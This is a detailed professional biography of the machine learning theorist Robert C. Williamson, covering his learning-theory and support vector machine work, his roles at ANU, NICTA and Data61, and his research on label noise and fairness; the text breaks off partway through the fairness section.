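# Robert C. Williamson: A Professional Biography, from ANU and NICTA to Tübingen

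## Engineering in Queensland and kernel machines in Canberra, 1984 to 2005

Robert C. Williamson, who goes by Bob, is an Australian machine learning theorist, born in 1962. He worked at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra from 1990 to 2020 and helped found the research institute NICTA. Since 1 April 2021 he has held the chair for Foundations of Machine Learning Systems at the University of Tübingen in Germany, which announced the appointment in *New professorship at the Department of Computer Science* (2021). Most of his papers are mathematical work on what a program can learn from data and how much data it needs. Searches for his name also turn up the geneticist Bob Williamson, another Fellow of the Australian Academy of Science, whose career went from Glasgow and London to Melbourne, according to the Encyclopedia of Australian Science and Innovation.

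Learning theory starts from a simple setting. A program receives a sample of pairs (x, y), say X-ray images and diagnoses, and picks a function f that predicts y from x. A loss function assigns a penalty to each prediction once the true outcome is known: 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one, or the squared difference if y is a number. The risk of f is its expected loss over the data it will meet. Schölkopf, Smola and colleagues (2000), in *New Support Vector Algorithms*, a paper that Williamson co-wrote, define it as

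R[f] = ∫ loss(f, x, y) dP(x, y),

where P is the probability distribution that generates the data. Nobody knows P, so nobody can compute the risk. What the program can compute is the average loss on its sample, the empirical risk. For one function fixed in advance, the law of large numbers brings the two together as the sample grows. But a learning program chooses f after it has seen the sample, and a function that merely memorises the examples has an empirical risk of zero and may be worthless on the next patient. So when does success on a sample carry over to new data? The classical answer is to limit the class of functions on offer, so that empirical risk and risk lie close together for every function in the class at once. Theorists call this uniform convergence, and much of what Williamson did in the 1990s was about when it holds.

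### Degrees and first posts

Williamson started out in electronics. According to *Professor Robert Williamson* (2015), a biography by the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), he was tinkering with circuits at eight and ran a ham radio station, call sign VK4ARW, in the 1970s. He took his three degrees in Brisbane: a bachelor's in electrical engineering at the Queensland Institute of Technology (now Queensland University of Technology), then a master's in 1986 and a doctorate in 1990 at the University of Queensland. The year of his bachelor's degree is uncertain, since his CV gives 1984 and his personal page, *Bob Williamson*, gives 1983.

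After a year as a lecturer at the University of Queensland, he moved to ANU in 1990. According to a speaker biography, CompCon's *Introducing*, he arrived as a postdoctoral fellow in systems engineering, but his CV lists him as a lecturer in the Department of Engineering from the same year. He may have held both posts in turn. ANU had just begun to teach engineering. He was the second academic it appointed to the programme, and he wrote seven courses for it from scratch. He later became a senior lecturer and then a reader, and from 2001 to 2005 he was professor in the Department of Telecommunications Engineering.

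### Arithmetic with uncertain numbers

Williamson wrote his doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Arithmetic*, under Tom Downs. Its title page gives the month as August, and later writers cite it as 1989, a year before the degree. It starts from the idea that nearly all numerical algorithms consist of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. If a computer could do those four operations on random variables (quantities described by a probability distribution instead of a single value), engineers could run their existing algorithms on uncertain inputs.

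If X, Y and Z are independent quantities, then V = X + Y and W = X + Z both contain X, so they tend to rise and fall together. A program that multiplies V and W as if they were independent will get the wrong distribution. Williamson called this the dependency error. It can arise even when the inputs are independent, because any calculation that uses a term twice creates dependence among its intermediate results.

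He saw no general solution and settled for a partial one, which he called dependency bounds: limits that hold whatever the dependence is. The simplest case has two events, each of probability 0.5. Let A be heads on a toss of a coin. If B is heads on the same toss, A and B occur together with probability 0.5. If B is tails on that toss, they never do. If B is heads on a second, unconnected coin, the figure is 0.25. Someone who knows only the two separate probabilities can therefore say that the joint one lies between 0 and 0.5, and no more. For events of probability a and b the rule is

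max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b).

George Boole knew these limits in the nineteenth century, though they are usually named after Maurice Fréchet. A similar rule applies to sums. Let F(x) be the probability that X is at most x, and G(y) the probability that Y is at most y. The probability that X + Y is at most z then lies between the largest value of F(x) + G(y) − 1 and the smallest value of F(x) + G(y), over all pairs with x + y = z, with both limits kept between 0 and 1. Suppose X and Y are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The probability that their sum is at most 0.5 is 0.125 if they are independent, but if their dependence is unknown, the rule only places it between 0 and 0.5.

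Williamson took these formulas from Frank, Nelsen and Schweizer, and he lists several other people who had found them independently. His own contribution was to rewrite the bounds in terms of the inverses of the distribution functions, which gave a fast and accurate algorithm for computing them. He also proved that as one averages more and more quantities of unknown dependence, the bounds turn into step functions whose position depends only on the smallest and largest values the quantities can take. At that point, plain interval arithmetic would do as well.

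Risk analysts, who use "risk" in its everyday sense, found a use for the method. Downs and Williamson (1990) published the journal version, *Probabilistic arithmetic. I*, in a journal on approximate reasoning. Ferson and Long (1995) then recommended dependency bounds for environmental risk assessment, because analysts seldom have data on how their variables move together and should not pretend otherwise. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) applied the argument to engineering in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. They use the "probability box", the set of all distributions that fit between a lower and an upper curve. In one of their examples, two events have probabilities 0.29 and 0.22. The probability that both occur is 0.0638 if they are independent, but 0.22, more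 than three times as high, if the second never occurs without the first. A fire or a flood can create this kind of dependence between failures of two safety systems.

An answer of "somewhere between 0 and 0.5" may be honest but too wide to help someone who has to decide, so the thesis also gives a method for tightening the bounds when the dependence is partly known. Later papers that cite Downs and Williamson include work on financial portfolios and on the effects of medical and economic treatments. Williamson left the subject in the 1990s and returned only decades later to imprecise probability, which describes uncertainty by a lower and an upper probability.

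### How many examples are enough

At ANU his main collaborator was Peter Bartlett, who worked in the university's research school for information sciences. Theorists already knew that a class of functions with yes-or-no outputs is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, meaning that some fixed amount of data is enough whatever the distribution. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that the functions in the class can label in every possible way. Neural networks, however, often output real numbers, and for such functions the test has to ignore variations too small to matter.

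Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire had proposed a measure that does this, the fat-shattering dimension. At a scale γ > 0, it is the largest number d for which there are points x₁, …, x_d and thresholds r₁, …, r_d such that, for every pattern of "above" and "below", some function in the class is at least γ/2 above the threshold at each "above" point and at least γ/2 below it at each "below" point. For the class of functions that never decrease and stay between 0 and 1, each threshold must be at least γ higher than the one before, so the dimension is 1/γ, rounded down. At γ = 0.1 it is 10. The dimension grows without limit as γ shrinks, but it is finite at any given scale.

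In *Fat-Shattering and the Learnability of Real-Valued Functions*, Bartlett, Long and Williamson (1994) proved that, under some restrictions on the noise, a class of real-valued functions is learnable from noisy examples if and only if its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale. Under somewhat different restrictions, which Gaussian noise satisfies, they showed that a class is learnable from polynomially many examples if and only if the dimension grows only polynomially as the scale shrinks. They proved analogous results for the agnostic setting, in which the class need not contain a correct function and the learner only has to come close to the best function in the class.

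Theorists kept refining this picture for three decades, mostly by working out the exact scale at which each implication holds. Earlier proofs of uniform convergence had lost a factor of two in the scale. In *Scale-Sensitive Shattering*, Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) closed a remaining gap by showing that three conditions are equivalent for bounded functions: agnostic learning to within γ/2 of the best, uniform convergence to within γ, and a finite dimension at every scale above γ.

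Practitioners want to know how many examples learning requires, as well as whether it is possible. Williamson, Bartlett and Wee Sun Lee, who wrote his ANU thesis on learning with neural networks, found that the number can depend on the shape of the class of functions. *The importance of convexity in learning with squared loss* (Lee, Bartlett and Williamson, 1998) considered agnostic learning to accuracy ε. If the class is convex, meaning that a weighted average of two members is also a member, and has finite pseudodimension (a relative of the VC dimension), the number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/ε. If the closure of the class is not convex, they claimed, a learner that must answer with a member of the class needs at least on the order of 1/ε² examples. For ε = 0.01, these figures are 100 and 10,000, before constants and logarithms. Neural networks with a fixed number of threshold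 units fall into the second group.

The reason is that two functions in a non-convex class can be nearly tied as the best approximation to the truth. This can happen when the truth lies midway between them and nothing else in the class is closer. The learner then has to choose between the two, and noise hides a difference of size ε until the sample size reaches about 1/ε². A convex class also contains the midpoint, which is a better choice than either function.

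Mendelson and Williamson (2002), in *Agnostic Learning Nonconvex Function Classes*, pointed out a gap in the proof. They also showed that even a nonconvex class allows the fast rate for most targets, those far enough from any target with more than one best approximation in the class. Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (2008), in *Correction to "The Importance of Convexity in Learning With Squared Loss"*, showed that the lower bound still holds for finite-dimensional classes and for classes whose closure is nonconvex when restricted to a finite set of inputs. These cases include every example in the original paper, including neural networks, so the corrected theorem is less general but nearly as useful.

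A third strand of Williamson's work, with John Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and Martin Anthony, dealt with guarantees that depend on the sample itself. Classical bounds apply to a class of functions chosen before any data arrive. But a classifier that separates its examples by a wide gap seems to deserve more trust than one with a narrow gap, and the gap can be measured only afterwards. Their 1998 paper showed how to use such evidence while keeping the guarantee valid, and helped to explain why the support vector machine worked.

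### Support vector machines with a readable parameter

In the late 1990s Williamson began working with Alex Smola and Bernhard Schölkopf, two young researchers from the GMD FIRST institute in Berlin. Smola also held a post in Williamson's department at ANU, and Schölkopf later settled in Tübingen. The three studied kernel machines, learning methods that compare examples using a similarity function called a kernel. Using a kernel amounts to fitting a linear rule in a space of very many dimensions without computing the coordinates.

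The best-known kernel machine is the support vector machine (SVM). It separates two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, by the flat boundary w·x + b = 0 that has the widest empty margin on either side. Classes overlap in real data, so the SVM must allow some examples inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. In the standard version, a constant C sets the trade-off between a wide margin and few violations. C has no natural scale, so the user can't tell from the problem whether to try 0.1 or 1,000.

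Schölkopf and colleagues replaced C with a parameter ν (the Greek letter nu) between 0 and 1. Schölkopf, Bartlett and colleagues had introduced ν two years earlier for regression, where it limits the fraction of points that may lie outside a tube around the fitted curve. For classification with n examples, the ν-SVM minimises

½‖w‖² − νρ + (1/n) Σ ξᵢ

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ, with every ξᵢ ≥ 0 and ρ ≥ 0.

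Here the margin has width 2ρ/‖w‖, and ξᵢ measures how far example i falls short of the margin. An example with ξᵢ > 0 is a margin error, meaning it lies inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. The term −νρ lowers the objective as ρ increases.

To see what ν does, look at the weights αᵢ (Lagrange multipliers) that the solution attaches to the examples. The boundary is built from them, w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, and the examples with αᵢ > 0 are the support vectors. Three facts about the weights are enough:

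- No weight exceeds 1/n, because that is the price the objective puts on each unit of ξᵢ.
- Every margin error has the full weight 1/n.
- If ρ > 0, the weights add up to exactly ν. Raising ρ slightly earns ν per unit and costs the sum of the weights, and at the optimum the two balance.

With 1,000 examples and ν = 0.1, each example's weight is at most 0.001 and the weights sum to 0.1. Every margin error has the maximum weight, so there can be at most 100 of them, and it takes at least 100 support vectors to reach the total. Therefore ν is an upper bound on the fraction of margin errors and a lower bound on the fraction of support vectors.

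Schölkopf and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions on the data and the kernel, both fractions approach ν as the sample grows. In their regression experiment on a noisy curve with ν = 0.2, none of 10 examples lay outside the tube and 40% were support vectors. With 100 examples, 14% lay outside the tube and 24% were support vectors. With 1,500, both fractions were 20%.

The choice of ν is limited because the two classes must share the total weight equally. If only 20 of 1,000 examples are positive, their combined weight cannot exceed 0.02, so ν cannot exceed 0.04. Using ν does not make the classifier more accurate, but its values have a clear meaning. A ν-SVM with ρ > 0 yields the same decision rule as a standard SVM with C = 1/ρ, and *Training Nu-Support Vector Classifiers*, a later study of algorithms for the method, describes the two as different problems with the same set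 of optimal solutions.

The paper also proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier's risk (its probability of misclassifying a new example) is at most ν plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows and as the margin widens. The proof covers a slightly simplified machine without the constant b. It uses an earlier result of Williamson, Smola and Schölkopf that the effective size of the class of linear rules in a high-dimensional space depends on the margin and not on the number of dimensions, which is why a kernel machine can work in a vast space without simply memorising. The guarantee is numerically very loose, however. The proof shows only that one constant in it is below 103, and at that ceiling a sample of 1,000 gives an upper limit of about 30 on a probability, even with the widest possible margin. The formula shows which changes would lower the limit, but users still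 choose ν by testing on held-out data.

The one-class SVM applies the same device when there is only one kind of example. An engineer may have thousands of recordings of a healthy engine and none of a failing one, and want to detect anything unusual. The one-class SVM maps the recordings into the kernel's high-dimensional space and looks for a flat boundary that separates most of them from the origin and lies as far from the origin as possible. In the original space, this boundary encloses the region where normal data lie, and the machine flags any new recording that falls outside it. As before, ν is an upper bound on the fraction of training examples that fall outside and a lower bound on the fraction that are support vectors. The method does not estimate how probable each recording is, which would be much harder in many dimensions.

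With Smola and Jyrki Kivinen, Williamson also developed a simple online SVM, which adjusts its rule after each example and gradually gives less weight to old ones. A 2002 paper of theirs, which RankDBLP lists as "Large Margin Classification for Moving Targets", covers the case where the right rule drifts over time.

The Australian Academy of Science, in its profile *Robert Williamson*, calls all three algorithms widely used and attributes their popularity partly to parameters that users can interpret. ANU's research portal lists 2,566 Scopus citations for *New support vector algorithms*, and standard software such as LIBSVM includes both the ν-SVM and the one-class SVM. Deep neural networks have since displaced kernel machines in vision, speech and language. Kernel methods are still used where data are scarce, and the one-class SVM remains a common baseline for detecting anomalies.

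### The learning theory community

The field's main meeting is COLT, then called the Conference on Computational Learning Theory. Williamson and David Helmbold were programme co-chairs in 2001, when COLT met jointly with its European counterpart in Amsterdam. In their *Preface* to the proceedings, Helmbold and Williamson (2001) report that the committee chose 40 papers from 69 submissions.

According to his CV, he was then president of the Association for Computational Learning, which runs the conference, from 2002 to 2004. Everyone who registers for COLT is a member for a year, and a board of six directors elects the president and picks the sites and programme chairs (Association for Computational Learning, *Assoc. for Comp. Learning*). His term probably began after the spring of 2002, since Kivinen and Sloan (2002) still thank Shawe-Taylor as chair of the steering committee in their *Preface*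 to that year's proceedings, dated April. The 2002 conference, held in Sydney, was the first after the American and European series had fully merged. In the same year Williamson became founding director of NICTA's laboratory in Canberra.

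## Leading research at NICTA and Data61, 2002 to 2017

Australia set up NICTA because it had little long-term research in computing and communications and wanted a centre large enough to matter internationally. On 22 May 2002 the federal government announced the winner of a competition for a A$129.5 million centre of excellence. It promised a headquarters and laboratory in Sydney and a second laboratory next to ANU in Canberra, according to the announcement quoted in *Design for the Information and Communications Technology (ICT) Centre of Excellence*. The founding members were ANU, the University of New South Wales and the governments of New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory. Brendan Nelson, the science minister, spoke of building a "critical mass" of researchers, according to IT World Canada, and the chief executive, Brian Anderson, planned to employ more than 300 people.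 NICTA was also supposed to train researchers and turn their results into products.

Williamson's CV records that he co-wrote the bid. He then ran the Canberra laboratory until early 2006. The CV dates that job from 2002, while CompCon and the speakers' agency Saxton date it from 2003. NICTA opened officially in February 2003, so he may have spent the first months setting up the laboratory. The laboratory's permanent A$60 million building opened in December 2007, according to ECD Online's *World-class ICT laboratory opens in Canberra* (2007).

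From 2006 to 2010 he was scientific director of the whole organisation. He evaluated its research, ran the internal competition for projects, designed the promotions process for technical staff and presented the results to an international advisory board. NICTA was by then expanding well beyond its two original cities. *AI@NICTA*, a survey by Barnes, Baumgartner and colleagues from NICTA's tenth year, describes five laboratories in four capitals and calls NICTA the largest research centre of its kind in Australia. At its peak it had about 700 people, half of them graduate students, and over its life it received more than A$600 million.

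He remained a professor at ANU throughout and headed its Computer Sciences Laboratory in 2008 and 2009. He spent four months of 2006 at a Max Planck institute in Tübingen, and nine months at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, where he visited the online services and advertising team in 2010.

He returned to lead NICTA's machine learning group from 2011 to 2015. Aditya Menon, later a close collaborator, joined him there. According to Williamson's CV, an independent international review in 2014 rated the group among the top five in the world, alongside Berkeley, Cambridge, Microsoft Research and a Max Planck institute. The CV doesn't include the reviewers' names or criteria, so the rating is hard to assess. Riley, in *Tapping the NICTA talent pool*, quotes the NICTA researcher Rami Mukhtar, who ranked the organisation's machine learning team fourth in the world by size, behind Google, Microsoft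 and Facebook. Both claims come from inside NICTA.

### Loss functions as mixtures

In the 1990s Williamson had mostly asked how much data a learner needs. At NICTA he began to study learning problems themselves and how a solution to one might help with another. His main collaborator was Mark Reid, who also worked at both ANU and NICTA. In *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, Reid and Williamson (2009) complained that machine learning had no agreed language for stating a problem and no basic parts for building larger ones, so engineers often had to start from scratch. They wanted to make machine learning a proper engineering discipline, and called their paper only a first step.

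They began with forecasts of events that either happen or don't. Suppose the true probability of an event is p and the forecaster reports q. The loss is ℓ₁(q) if the event happens and ℓ₀(q) if it doesn't, so the expected loss is

L(p, q) = p ℓ₁(q) + (1 − p) ℓ₀(q).

A loss is proper if, whatever p is, reporting q = p minimises this expected loss. Absolute error, which is 1 − q if the event happens and q if it doesn't, is not proper. When p = 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.42, but a forecast of 1 gives only 0.30, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. Under squared loss, the same two forecasts give expected losses of 0.21 and 0.30, so the honest forecast is better.

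The Bayes risk, B(p), is the lowest expected loss at a given p. For a proper loss it is L(p, p), and for squared loss it is p(1 − p).

The simplest proper losses come from decisions with a threshold. For example, a fruit grower might cover the trees whenever the forecast probability of frost is at least c. Covering them on a mild night costs c, and leaving them bare on a frosty one costs 1 − c. If the true probability of frost is p, the expected cost is c(1 − p) with covers and (1 − c)p without, so covering is better exactly when p is above c. The grower wants an honest forecast, because a wrong one can change the decision only for the worse. Reid and Williamson call the grower's loss the cost-weighted loss, ℓ_c.

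Every proper loss that charges nothing for a perfect forecast, apart from some badly behaved cases, is a weighted mixture of these simple ones:

ℓ(outcome, q) = ∫₀¹ ℓ_c(outcome, q) w(c) dc, with w(c) = −B″(c).

The loss can be pictured as the total bill for a district of growers who hear the same forecast but have different thresholds. The weight given to growers with threshold c is w(c). In the formula on the right, these weights equal the curvature of the Bayes risk with the sign reversed.

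Say the forecast is 0.7 and the frost comes. Growers with thresholds up to 0.7 covered their trees and pay nothing. Each of the others pays 1 − c, so the loss is

ℓ₁(0.7) = ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, taken from c = 0.7 to c = 1.

For squared loss, B(p) = p(1 − p) has second derivative −2, so w = 2 everywhere and the integral is 0.09, which equals the squared error (1 − 0.7)². Log loss is −ln q when the event happens. Its Bayes risk is the entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which gives w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)). The factor 1 − c cancels, leaving the integral of 1/c from 0.7 to 1, which is −ln 0.7, or about 0.357.

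Squared loss gives every threshold the same weight, while log loss gives a weight of 4 to the threshold 0.5 and about 101 to the threshold 0.01. Log loss therefore penalizes confident wrong forecasts far more heavily. If a forecaster says 0.01 and the event happens, the squared loss is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.6. A designer who knows which thresholds matter in an application can derive the loss from w instead of picking one out of habit.

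Reid and Williamson trace the mixture formula to Shuford and co-workers in 1966 and to a generalisation by Schervish in 1989. Their own contribution was mainly a set of connections, above all to the ways statisticians measure how far apart two distributions are.

Let P₁ be the distribution of some observation x when the event happens, and P₀ its distribution when it doesn't. An f-divergence between them is the average, under P₀, of f(P₁(x)/P₀(x)), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Each choice of f gives a different measure of separation. Seeing x can also reduce the Bayes risk. For a given proper loss and prior probability of the event, the reduction is always an f-divergence, and every f-divergence arises in this way from some loss. Österreicher and Vajda proved this correspondence in 1993. Reid and Williamson restated it in terms of weight functions, so that the weight function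 of a loss determines that of the matching divergence and vice versa.

For example, someone picks at random between a coin that lands heads with probability 0.8 and one that lands heads with probability 0.4. Without a toss, any guess about which coin it is will be wrong half the time. After one toss, the best rule is to guess the first coin on heads and the second on tails, which is wrong 30% of the time, so the toss cuts the risk by 0.2. The variational divergence between the two distributions is the sum of their absolute differences, |0.8 − 0.4| + |0.2 − 0.6| = 0.8, and a quarter of it is 0.2. When the prior is even, the reduction in risk is a quarter of the variational divergence for any two distributions. Under squared loss, the toss cuts the risk by about 0.042, which corresponds to another f-divergence, triangular discrimination.

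Estimating how different two distributions are and predicting which of them produced an observation are the same problem, so methods for one carry over to the other. Reid and Williamson found, for example, that maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel method for testing whether two samples come from the same distribution, is essentially a support vector machine. They also derived tighter bounds on how much worse a learner can do by minimising a convenient loss instead of the one that matters for the task. Their theory assumes that the true distributions are known, so it does not cover the errors that come from a finite sample.

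Many classifiers output an arbitrary real number, which a "link function" then turns into a probability. In *Composite Binary Losses*, Reid and Williamson (2009) extended the theory to this case and showed exactly when the combined loss is convex, and so much easier to minimise by computer. They found that on some problems, two convex losses cannot be ranked by how well they stand in for the loss of real interest. An appendix shows that no convex proper loss is robust to mislabelled examples, a difficulty Williamson returned to in 2015.

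The Bayes risk also governs how closely a learner can match the best of N experts when it hears their advice before each forecast. If the loss is "mixable" with constant m > 0, the learner can keep its total loss no more than (ln N)/m above the best expert's, however many forecasts it makes. For smooth, strictly proper losses on two outcomes, van Erven, Reid and Williamson (2012) showed in *Mixability is Bayes Risk Curvature Relative to Log Loss* that the largest such m is the minimum over c of log loss's weight divided by the loss's own weight. This m is 1 for log loss and 2 for squared loss.

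Williamson was elected a fellow of the Australian Academy of Science in 2012 and of the Australian Mathematical Society in 2016. The Academy seems to have honoured him mainly for his earlier work, since its profile of him singles out his theory of kernel machines and the three support vector algorithms he helped develop.

### Technology and Australia's Future

While he was group leader, Williamson also led a policy study. Ian Chubb, Australia's chief scientist, had asked the country's four learned academies (for the humanities, science, the social sciences, and technology and engineering) to examine major national problems together. Williamson and the engineer Robin Evans chaired the working group on technology, whose members included Genevieve Bell. The study took nearly three years, and Chubb launched the result in Canberra on 23 September 2015, according to ACOLA's *Adoption of new technologies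 crucial to Australia's future* (2015).

For *Technology and Australia's Future*, Williamson, Nic Raghnaill and colleagues (2015) were asked six questions: which technologies were affecting the country, how far anyone can anticipate new ones, what their impacts might be, what makes industry adopt them, what hinders new uses of computing, and how governments should keep such matters under review. Robin Batterham, a former chief scientist, put the request more bluntly in his preface, writing that the team was to identify the most promising technologies for Australia to pursue. The team answered that this was the wrong approach.

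The team mostly drew together existing research from history, economics, sociology and engineering, and tested it on case studies. ACOLA's web summary, *Technology and Australia's Future*, lists 13 supporting papers on subjects such as the car, genetically modified crops, energy storage, 3D printing and robots. Williamson co-wrote one on technology and work. He wrote another alone, on performance-based research funding, which he describes in the title as "an overly simplistic technological intervention".

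The central finding is that nobody can predict the long-term impact of a particular technology. Narrow improvements, such as the number of transistors on a chip, can be forecast over short periods and within limits. But the team thought technology changes much as species do, through new combinations of old parts, whose survival depends on an environment that is also hard to predict. The team's launch-day article in The Conversation, *Technology will play a starring role in Australia's future story*, points out that Moore's law did not help anyone foresee Uber. Still, general patterns recur. For example, several people often invent the same thing independently, and industries invested in an old technology tend to delay its successor.

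Most of the 18 findings follow from this uncertainty:

- Governments should pay for research into general-purpose technologies and not try to pick winners.
- Laws should deal with the effects of using a technology, not with the technology itself.
- Policy should proceed by trial: test something, learn from it, adapt, and accept that some attempts will fail.
- Schools and universities should make more room for tinkering, because people who can adapt will cope with whatever comes.
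- Common standards speed up adoption, because they make it easier to combine parts.

The team made one prediction of its own, that data analytics would transform most existing technologies, and it urged Australia to develop skills in the field. The prediction was reasonable in 2015, although machine learning was the lead author's own field.

The article in The Conversation dismisses "somewhat hysterical concerns" about robots taking all the jobs as having no basis in history, fact or logic. History offers many examples of new jobs replacing old ones, but the dismissal is too confident: if the long-term effects of a technology are as unpredictable as the report maintains, past experience can't rule out a different outcome this time. Batterham's preface repeats a forecast that about half of existing American jobs would be automated by 2030, though he lists it among the "wilder predictions".

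### The end of NICTA

By the time of the launch, NICTA had lost its independence. In its May 2014 budget, the federal government decided to stop funding NICTA after June 2016. Malcolm Turnbull, then communications minister, argued that NICTA's commercial income was growing fast enough for it to find money elsewhere. The figures in iTnews' *NICTA CEO resigns over clash with board* make this look optimistic. Partnerships with companies and government bodies had supplied about 15% of NICTA's funding a year earlier. The government expected about A$11 million of commercial revenue for the financial year, which would leave a gap of A$25 to 30 million a year once federal money ran out. Victoria had already withdrawn its support, and NICTA had cut half its laboratory staff there.

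NICTA's chief executive, Hugh Durrant-Whyte, resigned in late November 2014. He and the board disagreed about how to secure the organisation's future, particularly who should decide on the alternatives, according to a statement printed in The Register's *NICTA chief quits over future structure flap with board*. Duane Zitzner, a former Hewlett-Packard executive who had long advised NICTA, took over temporarily.

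A merger with CSIRO, the national science agency, was already being considered. CSIRO later told the Senate that in December 2014 it began looking for someone to run the combined body. It interviewed seven applicants and found one it could appoint, but that person withdrew (Economics Legislation Committee, *Answers to Questions on Notice*, 2016).

Williamson became acting and then interim chief executive during these negotiations. His CV dates this to the first half of 2015, but Saxton gives May to August. Saxton's dates fit better, since Zitzner left at the end of May and the merger went through in late August. While Williamson ran NICTA, its staff did not know whether they would be kept on. CSIRO had signalled that as many as 200 of the 350 employees could lose their jobs.

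On 28 August 2015 the government announced that NICTA would join CSIRO's digital research unit to form Data61, led by the technology entrepreneur Adrian Turner. In a statement published by CSIRO (2015), the ministers promised a "digital research powerhouse". The CSIRO staff association replied that the announcement came with no extra federal money, according to iTnews' *NICTA no more as CSIRO takes over*. CSIRO admitted to a "significant funding gap" and expected to shed duplicate support positions, but had no immediate plans to cut research. NICTA remained a legal entity for funding purposes until at least July 2016. Riley, in *NICTA now calls CSIRO home*, wrote that the merger marked a sad day and the end of a "bold experiment", and wondered whether NICTA's commercial mission could survive CSIRO's culture.

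Williamson moved to Data61 with his group and took on two jobs there. Until 2016 he headed its Analytics programme, which absorbed the machine learning group and was about three times the group's size. In this line-management post he was responsible for roughly a quarter of Data61's researchers. As chief scientist from 2015 to 2017, he evaluated all of Data61's research and set its scientific direction. From 2017 to 2020 he was a distinguished researcher there while holding his ANU chair.

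## Label noise, fairness and the Humanising Machine Intelligence project, 2015 to 2020

Williamson came to the ethics of machine learning through loss functions, working mostly with Aditya Menon from his NICTA group. They began with the technical problem of wrong labels in data, and by 2018 they were working on how a program should treat different groups of people.

### Learning from wrong labels

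In the simplest kind of labelling error, each label, +1 or −1, flips to its opposite with the same probability, which is below one half. Long and Servedio (2010) built a data set that a linear rule can classify perfectly, and proved that after even a few flips, minimising any of the usual convex losses may do no better than a coin toss. In *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) found a convex loss to which this result does not apply. Brendan van Rooyen, the lead author, also worked at ANU and NICTA.

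The support vector machine uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yv), where y is the label and v is the rule's score for the example. A positive v predicts +1, and a larger v means a more confident prediction. If the true label is +1 and labels are clean, scores of 1 and 3 both have zero loss. If 20% of labels flip, the average loss is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for a score of 1 and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for a score of 3. Training on flipped labels therefore tends to lower the most confident correct scores. A linear rule computes all its scores from the same few weights, so lowering some scores can make it misclassify other examples.

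The "unhinged" loss drops the floor at zero and is simply 1 − yv. Its expected value under random flips is

(1 − r)(1 − yv) + r(1 + yv) = 1 − (1 − 2r)yv.

The flips shrink the factor in front of yv but don't change its sign. The rule with the highest average yv on clean labels therefore also has the highest average on flipped ones, and the program doesn't need the value of r. This holds for any class of rules. Van Rooyen and his co-authors also proved that no other convex loss has a strong form of this property, except rescaled and shifted versions of this one.

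Because the loss has no lower bound, however, a program could keep lowering it by doubling all its scores, so the scores must be bounded, for example by limiting the size of the weights in a linear rule. The best rule then has weights proportional to the average of yx over the data, and it classifies a new case by whether it more closely resembles the positive or the negative examples. Statisticians had used this classifier for years, and a sufficiently constrained SVM gives the same answer, but the proof that it withstands random label flips was new.

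Long and Servedio's data set illustrates this. In the version that van Rooyen and colleagues used, all examples are positive. A quarter lie at (1, 0), a quarter at (0.5, 2.5) and half at (0.5, −0.5). Their average is (0.625, 0.375), and using it as the weights gives the three points scores of 0.625, 1.25 and 0.125, all correctly positive. Flipping 40% of the labels shrinks every expected score to a fifth of its size, but all remain positive. In 125 trials with 800 training examples each and 40% of labels flipped, the average error was 42% for the hinge loss, 22% for a non-convex loss called t-logistic, and zero for the unhinged loss.

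At a flip rate of 49%, the unhinged loss also failed in many trials, with an average error of 34%. The best rule is still the same, but it's much harder to find from a finite sample, because any shortfall measured on the flipped labels is 1/(1 − 2r) times as large on the clean ones, where r is the flip rate. This factor is 5 at a flip rate of 40% and 50 at 49%. The unhinged loss can also do worse than the hinge loss when labels are clean. On one real data set without flips, its error was 19%, against 5% for the hinge loss.

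The proof also assumes that every label is equally likely to flip. Records about people may well contain more mistakes for one group than for another, and the result does not cover that case.

### What fairness costs

Menon and Williamson next asked how much accuracy a classifier must give up to treat two groups alike. They worked out the theory in a 2017 preprint, *The cost of fairness in classification*, and presented their answer in *The cost of fairness in binary classification* at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in February 2018. According to Williamson's CV, the 2018 paper won the award for best technical contribution.

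Suppose a bank lends to people who will probably repay, and it approves applicants over 25 more often than younger ones. One ideal of fairness, demographic parity, requires the same approval rate in both groups. Another, equality of opportunity, requires the two groups to have the same approval rate among applicants who would repay. Real classifiers seldom meet either ideal exactly, so researchers measure how far they fall short, for example by the difference between the two approval rates or their ratio. American employment guidelines use the ratio, with 80% as the threshold.

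Menon and Williamson turned these measures into risks of the kind that learning theory already knew how to handle. Imagine someone who sees only the bank's decisions and tries to guess which group each applicant belongs to. If the bank approves 60% of older applicants and 40% of younger ones, the best guess is "older" for an approval and "younger" for a refusal, and it is wrong for 40% of each group. The difference in approval rates is always one minus twice this average error: here 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the approval rates were equal, the guesser would be wrong half the time. A fair classifier is therefore one that makes the group hard to guess, and the bank's problem is to minimise

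(risk in predicting repayment) − λ × (risk in guessing the group),

where λ sets how much accuracy the bank is willing to trade for fairness.

The solution has a simple form. Let p(x) be the probability that an applicant with data x will repay, and g(x) the probability that this applicant is over 25. Without a fairness requirement, the bank lends whenever p(x) is above some threshold c. With one, it should lend whenever

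p(x) > c + λ(g(x) − d),

where d is a fixed reference level. For the difference in approval rates, d is the share of applicants who are over 25. Say c and d are both 0.5 and λ is 0.2. An applicant whose data suggest a 90% chance of being over 25 then needs a repayment probability above 0.58, while one with a 10% chance needs only 0.42. If the bank knows everyone's age, the rule reduces to two thresholds, 0.6 for older applicants and 0.4 for younger ones. For equality of opportunity the correction multiplies p(x) instead of shifting the threshold.

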